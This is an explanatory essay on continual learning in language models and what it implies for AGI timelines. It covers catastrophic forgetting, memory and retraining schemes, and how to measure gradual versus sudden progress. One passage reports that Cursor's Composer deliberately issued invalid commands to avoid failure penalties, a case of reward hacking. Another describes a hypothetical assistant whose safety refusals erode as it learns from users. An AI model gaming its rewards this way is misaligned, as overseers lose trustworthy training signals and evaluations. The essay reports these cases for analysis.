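# Continual learning in AI: gradual improvement or sudden unlock, and what each implies for AGI timelines and economic forecasts

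## What it means for a deployed AI system to keep learning

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to keep improving through experience after its developer releases it, without losing what it learned before. People do this at work. A new employee makes mistakes, takes corrections, and does the job far better a year later. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly lack this ability. Their developers train them and then release them in a fixed form, so a model is the same after a million conversations as it was before the first. Researchers disagree about whether this will change gradually or suddenly, and the answer affects forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all knowledge work.

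### Weights, training and context

A language model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that determine which text it produces for a given input. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. In a long first stage called pretraining, the model predicts the next word in a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers then fine-tune the model in shorter rounds of training on selected material. Many also add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts mathematics or programming problems, a program checks each result, and the training procedure makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. RLVR doesn't need people to grade the results, but it works only where a program can tell good work from bad.

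A deployed model's weights do not change during ordinary use. Praising a chatbot for a good answer, for example, does not alter them, as the AI news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*. The model can still adapt to what is in its context window, which is the input it can take into account at one time, such as instructions, the conversation so far and uploaded files. If a user shows it three invoices in a house format, it will usually get the fourth right. This is called in-context learning. Some context windows now hold one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words), and two million is about 25 novels. But the window is still limited, and how well models use information in a very long input depends on where it appears.

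### Why released models stay frozen

The most obvious way for a deployed system to keep learning is to continue training it. The oldest obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities when its weights are trained on new material. This happens because the same weights serve many tasks, so an adjustment that helps with a new task can ruin performance on an old one. *Always-On Agents* (2026) traces the finding to McCloskey and Cohen, who described it in small neural networks in 1989.

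The problem has a simple formal statement. Suppose a model learns tasks 1 to k in order, and let L₁ be its expected error on task 1, L₂ its expected error on task 2, and so on. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, give the ideal as keeping the sum L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₖ low after every step, although the data from earlier tasks is mostly out of reach by then. Plain training on task k pushes down Lₖ and ignores the rest of the sum. (Some of the measured damage is less bad than it looks. Hou and colleagues cite work by Zheng and others in which part of the loss turned out to be recoverable: the knowledge was still there, and the model had stopped applying it to the old task.)

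Continual learning requires acquiring new abilities as well as keeping old ones, since even a frozen model forgets nothing. Researchers call keeping old abilities stability and acquiring new ones plasticity, and they describe a trade-off between the two. *From Weights to Features* (2026) treats them as separate requirements because a method that protects old knowledge too strongly leaves the model unable to learn new tasks.

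Another consideration is sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves per example or attempt. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on an essay by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), named it as one of two ways in which current AIs learn worse than people. The other was reliably judging whether their own work went well. An employee may get useful feedback a few times a week. Learning by trial and error, by contrast, takes massive amounts of interaction, according to a paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik that The Indian Express describes in *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* (2026).

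Cost is another reason for freezing. Updating a model does not always require retraining it on everything it already learned plus the new material, although Transformer says it does. Hou and colleagues describe a cheaper recipe that raises the size of the training steps again and mixes a little of the old data in with the new. With it, models of 405 million and 10 billion weights absorbed new text with almost no loss. Those models are small by current standards, though, and the recipe is for bulk text, not for lessons picked up in one workplace. Providers also save money by serving many users at once from one shared set of weights, and they would lose much of that saving if every user had a full private copy.

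Learning after deployment can also make safety tests out of date. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the current sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing the model makes the evaluation informative because users get the same model that testers examined. The article gives the invented example of a coding assistant that keeps learning. When it refuses a request, users push back, often saying, and often truthfully, that they are security professionals. If the assistant updates on whatever satisfies users, it will refuse less and less, and after six months the test report will no longer describe the deployed model, even though nobody has attacked it. Ordinary forgetting could also erase the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests, because that training is stored in the same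 weights as everything else.

Transformer notes that if a model updated on every piece of feedback, bad actors could easily push it into racism. No frontier model learns this way, so the evidence for such dangers is indirect, but a milder version of the problem has appeared in practice. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command. Composer then began deliberately issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

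Deployed models still normally had frozen weights in the autumn of 2026. That October, Google researchers published a method for moving recent experience into a model's weights during scheduled offline phases. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* discussed what would follow if Google shipped the method.

### Four things that share one name

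People use "continual learning" for at least four arrangements. They differ in what lasts, who gets the benefit, and for how long.

| Arrangement | What persists | For whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning within a session | Material in the context window | The user in that session | Until the session ends or the window overflows |
| Notes or a database outside the model | Stored text, which the system looks up later | The user or team that owns the store | Until someone deletes or replaces it |
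| Periodic retraining on usage data | Changed weights in a new version | Everyone who uses the model | Until later training erodes it |
| Weight updates for one user or firm | Changed weights, often in a small add-on | That user or firm | As long as the add-on stays in use; a new base model may need a new one |

Models can learn quite well within a session. Patel describes writing an essay with a model, passage by passage. Its first suggestions were bad, so he rewrote a paragraph and showed it to the model, and the next suggestions improved. The model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended.

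The usual remedy is to save notes for the model to read later. Each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, begins with an empty conversation, but Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that instruction files written by the user and notes Claude writes for itself from the user's corrections both carry over. A related technique, retrieval-augmented generation, fetches relevant passages from a database and puts them into the context window. In both cases, the model has to read the information again each time.

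Cursor's system is the clearest public case of periodic retraining. It collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns them into reward signals, uses those to adjust all the model's weights, tests the result and releases it if nothing important got worse. The cycle takes about five hours. What one customer teaches the model affects the version every customer uses, but only very slightly. By contrast, OpenAI does not by default train its models on content from business accounts, according to its *Memory in ChatGPT*, so what a firm's staff teach ChatGPT stays out of the general model.

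Some companies, mostly start-ups, also update weights for a single firm. The common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the main model unchanged. The founders of Engram, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, say they train such add-ons for individual teams on the teams' own documents and interactions. Trajectory lets customers retrain an openly available model on feedback from their own work, and Inc. Russia names the legal AI firm Harvey among Trajectory's users. When Cursor described its system, it was still only exploring versions for particular organisations. These are the companies' own descriptions of their products, and we can't tell from them how much the models improve.

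### Three hard cases

Hou and colleagues define learning during use broadly. The system must write something back that influences its later behaviour, whether into weights, a memory store or a library of reusable skills. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses a much narrower definition in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. His central examples are AlphaZero, a game-playing program, after a million games against itself, and a human brain after 20 years in a new career. Both involve permanent changes to the weights (or the brain's equivalent), and both produce new ways of understanding a subject as well as new facts about it. The definition at the head of this section falls between the two. It requires lasting improvement in the system's work but does not specify where that improvement is stored.

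ChatGPT stores facts about its users. It draws on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps, and a saved memory stays until the user deletes it. It also updates what it knows about the user by reviewing past chats in the background. OpenAI had used this method alongside saved memories for about a year before it began to roll out a stronger version in June 2026. Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* (2026) reports that saved memories often went stale or contradicted one another. This kind of memory easily passes the persistence test, but whether it counts as improvement depends on the fact stored. Knowing that a user is vegetarian improves the chatbot's restaurant suggestions without making it better at judging restaurants.

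A reader described a similar case to Byrnes, in which an agent records the user's favourite colour in a database, and he answered that this was definitely not what he meant. The reader objected that such a database could in principle hold the contents of a thousand textbooks nobody has written yet. The objection is fair, and the disagreement is about whether a model can use knowledge it holds only as text. Byrnes thinks that a model given a giant textbook on a completely unfamiliar science, with no weight updates, could not understand the field well enough to criticise it or build on it, though he reports no experiment to support this. *Prosaic Continual Learning* is more hopeful about notes because newer models use them better. Its example of poor use is Kimi K2.5, which kept bringing up a stored note about apples when it was irrelevant.

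A coding agent that compresses its session is harder to classify. When a conversation in Claude Code grows too long, the system replaces it with a structured summary. This usually preserves what the agent has learned quite well. But Patel found that after compression, Claude Code would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it. The agent had learned something and then failed to keep it, so in those cases it did not meet the definition. A better summary would have prevented the loss, but to write one, the agent would have needed to know in advance which reasons would matter.

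A model retrained every week on everyone's data improves through experience, and the improvement lasts if the developer keeps forgetting under control. Each version is fixed while it serves users, so the learning belongs to the service as a whole. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that monthly retraining of this kind improves a model's general picture of the world but doesn't give it continuously updated knowledge of its own situation, so the model still couldn't take over whole jobs. That seems right about jobs, but the retraining is still a form of learning, though an impersonal one. A user who corrects the model on Monday can't count on next week's version to reflect the correction, because one correction among billions of tokens barely changes the shared weights. Often it shouldn't change them much, since other users may want the opposite.

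### The video editor and the saxophone

Patel sets a far more demanding standard. After six months, an AI video editor should understand his preferences, his channel and what works for the audience as deeply as a human editor would by then, and be able to act on that understanding. He wants the same for any white-collar job, with learning as quick and natural as a person's. In June 2025 he gave even odds of this by 2032. He writes that his human editors became very good by noticing many small things for themselves, without anyone having to design a training exercise for each part of their work.

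To show why written notes may not be enough, he imagines a saxophone teacher who gives each student only one attempt. Children normally learn by blowing into the instrument, listening to the sound and adjusting. This teacher instead sends the student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice and fails, and the teacher improves the notes for the student after that. Each student represents a new session with a model, and the notes represent its instructions or memory file. The notes get longer and better, but no student develops the skills that come only from practice, because none of them plays twice.

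The comparison somewhat understates how useful notes can be. Playing the saxophone depends on breath and fingers, while much office work depends on things people can write down, and Patel expects summaries to hold up better in software engineering, which is mostly text. His students are also beginners, whereas a language model is already competent when it starts a task. It is more like a professional musician joining a new band, and good notes would help such a musician a great deal. The argument still holds for judgement that people exercise without being able to explain it. An editor who has cut forty episodes for one channel may know that a clip runs too long but be unable to write down a rule for the next editor.

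Greenblatt disputes the practical conclusion. He thinks simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would be enough for the podcasting tasks Patel describes, such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, and that the AI could probably run the training itself. Nobody offered this as an easy-to-use feature when he wrote, but Engram and Trajectory are now trying to sell something close to it.

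## What "gradual" and "sudden" mean here

Forecasters who expect a gradual path think AI systems will get better at learning on the job in many small steps, with developers releasing each improvement and people using it. Those who expect a sudden unlock think the ability will stay absent, or nearly useless, until one advance brings it close to human level. Both views are about what AI systems can do, but people often support them with evidence about something else, such as a new training method or a rise in sales.

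### Technique, capability and value

Technique, capability and economic value can each improve gradually or suddenly, regardless of how the other two change. The technique is the method itself, such as a way of writing a week's lessons into a model's weights. The capability is what the method lets a system do, for example how much better it edits videos after six months on one channel. The economic value is what that improvement is worth to the system's users.

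AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012, is a case where the technique changed more abruptly than the capability. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of abrupt advances in technology by a small research group, put its error rate less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend, although that trend covered only two years of contests. Nuclear weapons are a case where capability jumped. They raised the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress at earlier rates. But AI Impacts found no clear gain in cost-effectiveness, on weak evidence. (Cost per unit of blast leaves out most of what made the bomb important.)

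Smooth technical progress can also produce a jump in results. Aircraft improved step by step after 1903, but they didn't raise the record speed for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. When one did in 1919, the record speed for carrying a military payload across rose by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

A new learning method could appear suddenly and still count as gradual if it worked poorly at first and improved over several years, as in-context learning did after GPT-3. Its economic value could take longer to appear, because firms need time to reorganise work around a new ability, and revenue might come later still.

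### Continuity and speed

Progress can be continuous and still very fast. If a system's ability to learn rose by 10% a week, no single update would look remarkable, but after a year the ability would be about 140 times what it was. A sudden jump can also be followed by a long period without progress. AI Impacts estimates that Egypt's early pyramids put the record for the tallest structure more than a thousand years ahead of its trend, but nobody built anything taller than the tallest of them for nearly four thousand years.

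*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses world economic output to show how easily people confuse gradual and sudden change. Over 10,000 years, output roughly follows a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. The whole curve can look like a single trend, but on a scale of millennia the industrial revolution looks sudden. The essay calls such growth "continuous, but fast". It follows the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expected AI capable of producing 50% economic growth to arrive some years before AI capable of producing 100%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, also an AI safety researcher, argued in 2008 that an AI improving its own design would either run out of improvements quickly or take off, and that steady growth in between was unlikely. According to the essay, both sides roughly agree that progress will be very fast once AI reaches human level, and they disagree mainly about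 what happens before then.

The essay argues that progress is usually continuous because a team that can do something well in a year can usually do it slightly less well in 0.9 years. Most technologies combine many smaller inventions and work passably without some of them. The essay allows two kinds of exception. Some technologies, such as the fission bomb, do nothing until every necessary part is in place. Others advance abruptly because few people are working on them, as when the Wright brothers made several breakthroughs in powered flight in quick succession. Continual learning is no longer neglected, so a sudden unlock would probably have to be of the first kind, with a method that did almost nothing until someone added the last component.

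By this definition, someone can expect human-level learning within two years without expecting an unlock, because two years might be enough for a dozen releases, each somewhat better than the last.

### Counting years of progress

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress arrive at once. Suppose a metric stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. They took five, so the machine is 95 years early. As a formula:

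years early = (new value − old value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

A jump of 10 to 100 years counts as a moderate discontinuity, and one of 100 years or more counts as large. The researchers also judge whether each jump is robust, meaning the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point really departs from it.

Whether an advance counts as gradual or sudden depends on how one draws the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds a jump in computer chess in 2007 worth a bit over five years of progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds a four-year jump in 2008 and none larger than ten years between 1984 and 2018. These are probably two measurements of the same advance.

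The survey covered 38 trends, and 12 of them (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. That is an upper limit on how common such jumps are, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain them. The average trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, but these jumps accounted for 14% of its progress. The yearly rate is the better guide to whether a jump will come next year, while the share of progress is more relevant to how AI will come to learn on the job, assuming it does. Neither figure is specific to AI, since chess and image recognition were the only AI trends in the survey.

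The jumps were much more common in single features of products, such as the size of ships, than in measures closer to a product's main purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. The 16 trends in single features averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more. The six trends closer to a product's main purpose averaged 0.3, and none of those jumps was large. Six trends are too few to prove much, but the difference is suggestive. Retaining lessons is one feature of an AI system, and it could jump while the system's usefulness at work rose more smoothly.

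The measure fails when there was no earlier progress, because the formula then divides by zero. The first scooter of a new brand, for example, would count as infinitely many years early. AI Impacts handles such cases separately, but anyone who thinks present systems can't learn on the job at all could count the first one that learns anything as an infinite jump. A broader metric avoids this by measuring how much better a system does a job after six months, whether the improvement comes from notes, periodic retraining or anything else. Present systems would then score above zero on at least some jobs, and an important new ability should still show up as a jump.

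### A job with ten parts

Smooth learning can produce a steep rise in value. Suppose a job has ten parts that must all succeed, and an AI system gets each part right with probability *p*. If failures are independent and nobody fixes them, the system completes the job with probability *p*¹⁰. The table compares this probability with two measures of the system's work when a person helps.

| Reliability of each part | Whole job done, no repair | Whole job done, half of failures repaired | Average parts done correctly by the AI |
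|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 35% | 8.0 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 60% | 9.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 78% | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 95% | 9.9 |

Suppose the system learns, so that its reliability rises from 0.80 by one percentage point a month. The completion rate rises from 11% to 35% over the first ten months and reaches 90% nine months later. An employer who will hand over the job only at 90% pays nothing for 19 months and then hands over the whole job. The system's value to that employer jumps, even though the system learned at a steady rate.

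The curve is much flatter if a colleague can easily fix whatever the AI gets wrong. The useful measure is then the last column of the table, which rises only from 8.0 parts to 9.9, so the system is already worth a lot at 0.80 and slightly more with each improvement. This depends on how hard the errors are to find. If the colleague has to redo each part to check it, the AI saves no work, and the curve is steep again.

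The completion rate also depends on whether the parts fail independently. If a single misunderstanding at the start ruins all ten parts, and they all succeed without one, the completion rate is *p*, or 80% at a reliability of 0.80. Real jobs probably fall between that and the 11% for independent failures. If a program can check each part reliably and the AI gets a second, independent attempt at any part that fails, a reliability of 0.80 becomes 0.96, and the 11% rises to 66%.

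The parts may also differ in reliability. With nine parts at 0.99 and the tenth at 0.10, the system finishes 9% of jobs. Improving the tenth part alone to 0.90 raises the completion rate to 82%. People who expect an unlock often have something like this in mind, with learning on the job as the one part that current systems do badly. But the completion rate rises in proportion to the tenth part's reliability, so the value jumps only if that part improves suddenly.

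Whether progress looks smooth also depends on the scale. Raising reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the errors, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 removes nine-tenths of them, which may be much harder. If errors halved every six months instead, the completion rate would rise from 11% to 35%, 60%, 78% and 88%, with the gains shrinking after the first year. A sharp rise in completed jobs is therefore weak evidence of an unlock unless we also know how the reliability of the parts changed.

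### Reasoning models in 2024

Reasoning models are the closest recent precedent for an unlock. They work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The score on any one test follows an S-shaped curve as the index rises, so a small gain in general capability can look like a leap on that test. The index is less prone to this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in June 2024, scored 130.0 on the index. The score for o1-preview was 135.8 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data and 135.2 in an earlier edition, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores. The next table converts the increase between these two models into time, using AI Impacts'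 formula and several earlier rates of progress.

| Baseline | Points a year | Progress in the step | How early it came |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 3.0 | 23 months | 20 months |
| Best non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 | 12 months | 9 months |
| Best models before April 2024 | 8.3 | 8 months | 5 months |
| Best models after April 2024 | 15.5 | 4 months | 1 month |

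The rates in the last two rows come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the final one includes the reasoning models themselves. No baseline gives anything close to ten years. The score for o1-preview is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 132.2 to 139.3. With the 6-point baseline, the model therefore came two to 16 months early. Its score was even within the range that Epoch AI's trend allowed for the next record by a non-reasoning model. By December, the full version of o1 had reached 142.7, clearly outside that range.

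Epoch AI found that progress sped up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The best-fitting date for the change is April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Reasoning models could still be the cause, even though o1-preview came out five months later, in September. The fitted lines had to meet at the turning point, so the fit can't show a jump, and a jump in September could have pulled the estimated date earlier. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says that a single turning point is a simplification and that real accelerations might be more continuous.

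Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allowed for both a jump and a change of slope. On three of four measures, this model predicted later results best and showed a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well. Those three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where RLVR works best. The fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

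Reasoning models brought both a jump and a change of slope, and the slope has mattered more. In mid-September 2024, the line for reasoning models was about 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models. If the non-reasoning line had continued unchanged to June 2026, the gap would have grown to about 18 points. The initial jump accounts for roughly a quarter of that gap, and faster progress since then accounts for the rest.

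It is harder to tell how much of the change came from reasoning, because developers were also using more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computation to answer questions. The best non-reasoning models were improving quickly too, from 127.6 in April 2024 to 134.3 in October, or about 12 points a year.

By the definition used here, this was not an unlock. Models were already useful before September 2024, and the first reasoning models were only months ahead of the trend. But AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is too high for this debate. Going from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 in one day would have been a jump of 20 points, or a little over three years of progress at 6 points a year. Most people would call that sudden, but under AI Impacts' threshold it would not count as even a moderate discontinuity.

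These conversions also treat a point as the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, argues that modelling assumptions determine the spacing between scores, much as they do for IQ. The values may change again, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a new statistical method for the index in November 2026. An index made up mostly of one-off tests could also largely miss an improvement in learning on the job. A model that got much better over six months with one employer might start with the same score as a model that never improved.

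## Whether AGI needs continual learning, and whether it would be enough

Patel thinks the ability to learn on the job is the main difference between employees and today's models. In June 2025, he guessed that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away. He disagreed with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who had said on Patel's podcast that white-collar tasks would be automated within five years even if progress stalled, because companies could easily collect training data on each task.

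### Patel's argument

Patel's reasoning comes to this:

1. Most jobs depend on local knowledge that people gain by doing them.
2. Developers can't train that knowledge into a model beforehand.
3. Present models can't acquire it at work and keep it.
4. So present models can't replace most workers.

If jobs depend on local knowledge that an AI can't be trained on beforehand, then any AI that does nearly all knowledge work must learn on the job. Continual learning would then be necessary for AGI, regardless of how well current models do it.

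Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, illustrates the argument with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel doesn't dispute this, but argues that it wouldn't be worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for that laboratory's next small task. A person would learn both tasks without a custom pipeline. He thinks people do a hundred things a day that require this kind of judgement and context, and that these things change from day to day.

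The claim that developers can't train local knowledge in beforehand rests partly on cost, and costs can fall. A company could adapt a general model to legal work, a law firm could adapt that version to its own documents, and a team within the firm could adapt it again. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, points out how much society already spends on training people. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a subsidised residency. Few firms have put anything like that effort into one AI system, and Mowshowitz expects the investment to look better with time. But a doctor's training lasts for a career, while training a model for a task that changes next month may never be worth the cost, however low it falls.

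Patel has held the same conclusion since June 2025, but many of his reasons have changed. He first argued from the more than one hundred hours he had spent on AI tools for his podcast, and he saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into language models. In December he argued from what AI companies were buying. By 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he named several candidate methods and thought the models' architecture was probably not the bottleneck. He also sketched how learning might work at the end of 2027. A model would work alongside someone for a week and, if it got a thumbs up, write what it had learned into its weights.

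### Training the skills in beforehand

AI companies buy large numbers of practice environments where models learn tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. In December, Patel thought this was hard to reconcile with believing that AGI was close. He reasoned that there is no point in training models to use individual programs in advance if they will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't imminent if they won't.

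Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different explanation in Patel's February 2026 interview with him, *We are near the end of the exponential*. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise as the range of tasks widens, so training doesn't aim to cover every skill. He compared this to the early GPT models. GPT-1, trained on a narrow range of fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2, trained on a wide range of web pages, began to do things nobody had taught it, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices. He says Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from tasks a program can check to tasks it can't, though he gave no figures.

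If he is right, practising many narrow tasks could produce a general learner, and Patel's dilemma disappears. Patel now calls this an open empirical question, but he has doubts because the training data is so specific. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he mentions advertisements for specialists who will convert old documents into polished Word files, and says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. A model that generalised well shouldn't need so much expert data to work with Word. But a company might pay for that data simply because customers want better Word files this year.

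Patel's largest concession, in the same essay, is that developers can train AI for common tasks, and that even very inefficient training pays when its cost is spread over billions of sessions. His argument then applies only to work unlike anything in the training data. He says that how much of this work a job contains is more a question about jobs than about AI. He thinks software engineers meet such problems daily, and he would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026. He doesn't estimate the share for white-collar work as a whole, so it is hard to say how many jobs his argument still applies to.

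Training in advance also requires tasks that are what Patel calls "grindable", meaning that many copies of the model can attempt the same task in parallel from identical starting points. Programming is grindable because a thousand agents can each get a copy of the same project and try to add the same feature. Ordering something online is just as easy to check, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through its checkout. Developers therefore have to build replicas of such sites, which takes a lot of labour. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at programming or mathematics.

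It isn't clear how slow that progress has been. Amodei recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months. But OSWorld runs on virtual machines that testers can reset, so it is the kind of setting where progress should be fast on Patel's account.

Grindability matters more for work whose results come late and only once. Nobody can rerun an election to find out which speech won it, and it may take years to learn whether a new company has succeeded. An employee with a weekly review gets 26 reviews in six months, while common reinforcement learning methods have a model make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. To learn much from 26 reviews, a system needs something closer to human sample efficiency. Simulations could help in some fields, but the accuracy of a simulated electorate depends on how well its builders understand voters.

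### Other weaknesses and other tools

Greenblatt agrees that learning on the job is very useful and doubts that AI would automate office work on a massive scale without further progress. But in his comment on Patel's June essay, he disagrees about what was holding models back at the time. Coding agents couldn't match people given three hours for a task, which he attributes mostly to the agents being confused or bad at managing their work. Companies therefore had easier problems to fix first. If he is right, the lack of products that learned on the job was weak evidence that they were hard to build.

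Agents can now handle much longer tasks, which weakens this objection. Even a new employee learns little about a job in three hours, but a lack of accumulated experience should matter more as models get better at long projects. Greenblatt was also describing only which weakness mattered most in 2025, and AGI could still need continual learning after developers have fixed the others.

He also thinks the gap between people and models is a matter of degree. He says people learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and then adjusting. Reinforcement learning could work the same way, though it would need more examples and rely on less reliable judgement, and AI is improving in both respects. Companies can also make up for inefficient learning by using more computing power to learn from scarce feedback, or by teaching a model a skill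 once and using it in every copy. Greenblatt expects AI to fully automate AI research before it matches the best people at learning from a few examples.

This means AGI might need continual learning even if the systems that invent it do not. In December, Patel found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century. One reader of his essay answered that such systems would only have to speed up ordinary AI research by writing code, analysing experiments and suggesting new ones. By 2026, Patel treated the question as open and promised a separate essay on it.

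Mowshowitz disputes a different step. He thinks models stuck at roughly their 2025 level, without continual learning, would still transform the economy, because firms would reorganize work around what the models do well. That may be right, but it doesn't bear on AGI as defined here, because those firms could be far more productive and still need people for whatever the models couldn't learn.

Mowshowitz also thinks ordinary tools would fix much of what frustrates Patel. A user could start each session with examples of passages they had rewritten, or train a small set of add-on weights on their preferences. A comment in the code could give the reason for an optimisation, so the agent would see it before undoing the work. In the saxophone example, a developer can send in the same student, in the same mental state, as many times as necessary, with better tools each time. Mowshowitz guesses that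 about ten such tricks together would be enough, though he admits he hasn't combined them himself. This seems likely to work for tastes and house rules, but users who can't say what they want would first have to find examples that show it.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, goes further in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He expects that scaling up present systems will produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". He says that models already pick up subtle context very quickly and that ChatGPT's memory had become far better for him. He thinks wanting AI to learn as people do is a mistake, as it would be to want an airliner to fly like a bird. Lambert also considers existing models to be AGI already, so he is asking only whether progress will stall without continual learning.

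He and Patel disagree less than the essay's title suggests. A system that was indistinguishable from a human learner would be learning continually, whatever mechanism it used. They do disagree about whether scale will produce one. On learning during training, Patel has a calculation against it. In the usual formula for pretraining, a model with N weights trained on D tokens has an error of

error = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

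where E is the error no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. In DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, α was 0.34 and β was 0.28. When a developer balances size and data to get the lowest error for a given amount of computation, the size term A/Nᵅ is about 0.82 times the data term B/Dᵝ. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large without any increase in error. That would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 8.5, since 1.82 raised to the power 1/0.28 is about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten.

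The gap he wants to explain is much larger. He estimates that people take in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, or roughly 50,000 to 500,000 times as many. Larger models alone can't make up that difference. But the formula describes training from random weights, not how well a trained model can learn from its context window. Lambert and Amodei are both betting largely on learning from context.

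### Six months in a context window

Employers often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. If a context window could hold everything the employee saw in that time, a model's weights might never need to change.

Amodei's main example is programming. He says the model's unfamiliarity with a codebase isn't one of the main complaints about Claude Code. A new engineer might take six months to understand that codebase, whereas the model reads it into its context window. Patel replied that a codebase is an unusually good written record of what an engineer needs to know, and that he didn't know how many other jobs have such a record. Patel also mentioned a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done. Amodei said the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable, and put the overall speed-up from coding models at perhaps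 15–20%.

He would handle Patel's video editor in a similar way. The AI would watch the earlier interviews, study the history of edits, read the audience's reactions and question the staff. It would collect six months of background at the start instead of building it up on the job. This could work well for anything that was recorded, but an editor's reasons for rejecting a cut often aren't, so the system would have to infer them from the finished episodes.

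Amodei describes learning in the context window as like human learning on the job, but a little weaker and more short-term. He thinks this, together with the broad knowledge that models gain in training, "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners. He isn't sure, and says there may be gaps. He said of continual learning, "I think you get most of the way there without it." Anthropic is working on it anyway, and he saw a good chance of success within a year or two.

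The context window might not have to be much larger than it is now, at least for text. Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. Over six months of 40-hour weeks, that is about 2 million words, or nearly 3 million tokens. But an hour of video uses about a million tokens, so six months of full-time viewing would take about a billion.

Memory is a bigger constraint. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache. According to Patel, this takes 320 kilobytes per token in Llama 3 70B, an openly available model with 70 billion weights. Three million tokens would take about a terabyte, seven times as much memory as the weights, and every user would need a separate cache. A billion tokens would take 320 terabytes. These figures are for one older model and aren't a limit, because newer techniques shrink the cache.

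Users also report that models get worse at taking everything into account when the input is very long. Amodei suggested that this can happen when developers train a model on short inputs and then serve it with long ones. He called long context an engineering problem that companies can solve by training on longer inputs and finding the memory to serve them. In response to this remark, Patel later asked why practice at office tasks would carry over to building a business if skill with short inputs doesn't carry over to long ones. He added that he might be reading too much into the remark. He probably was, because handling an input of unfamiliar length is a much narrower problem than doing unfamiliar work.

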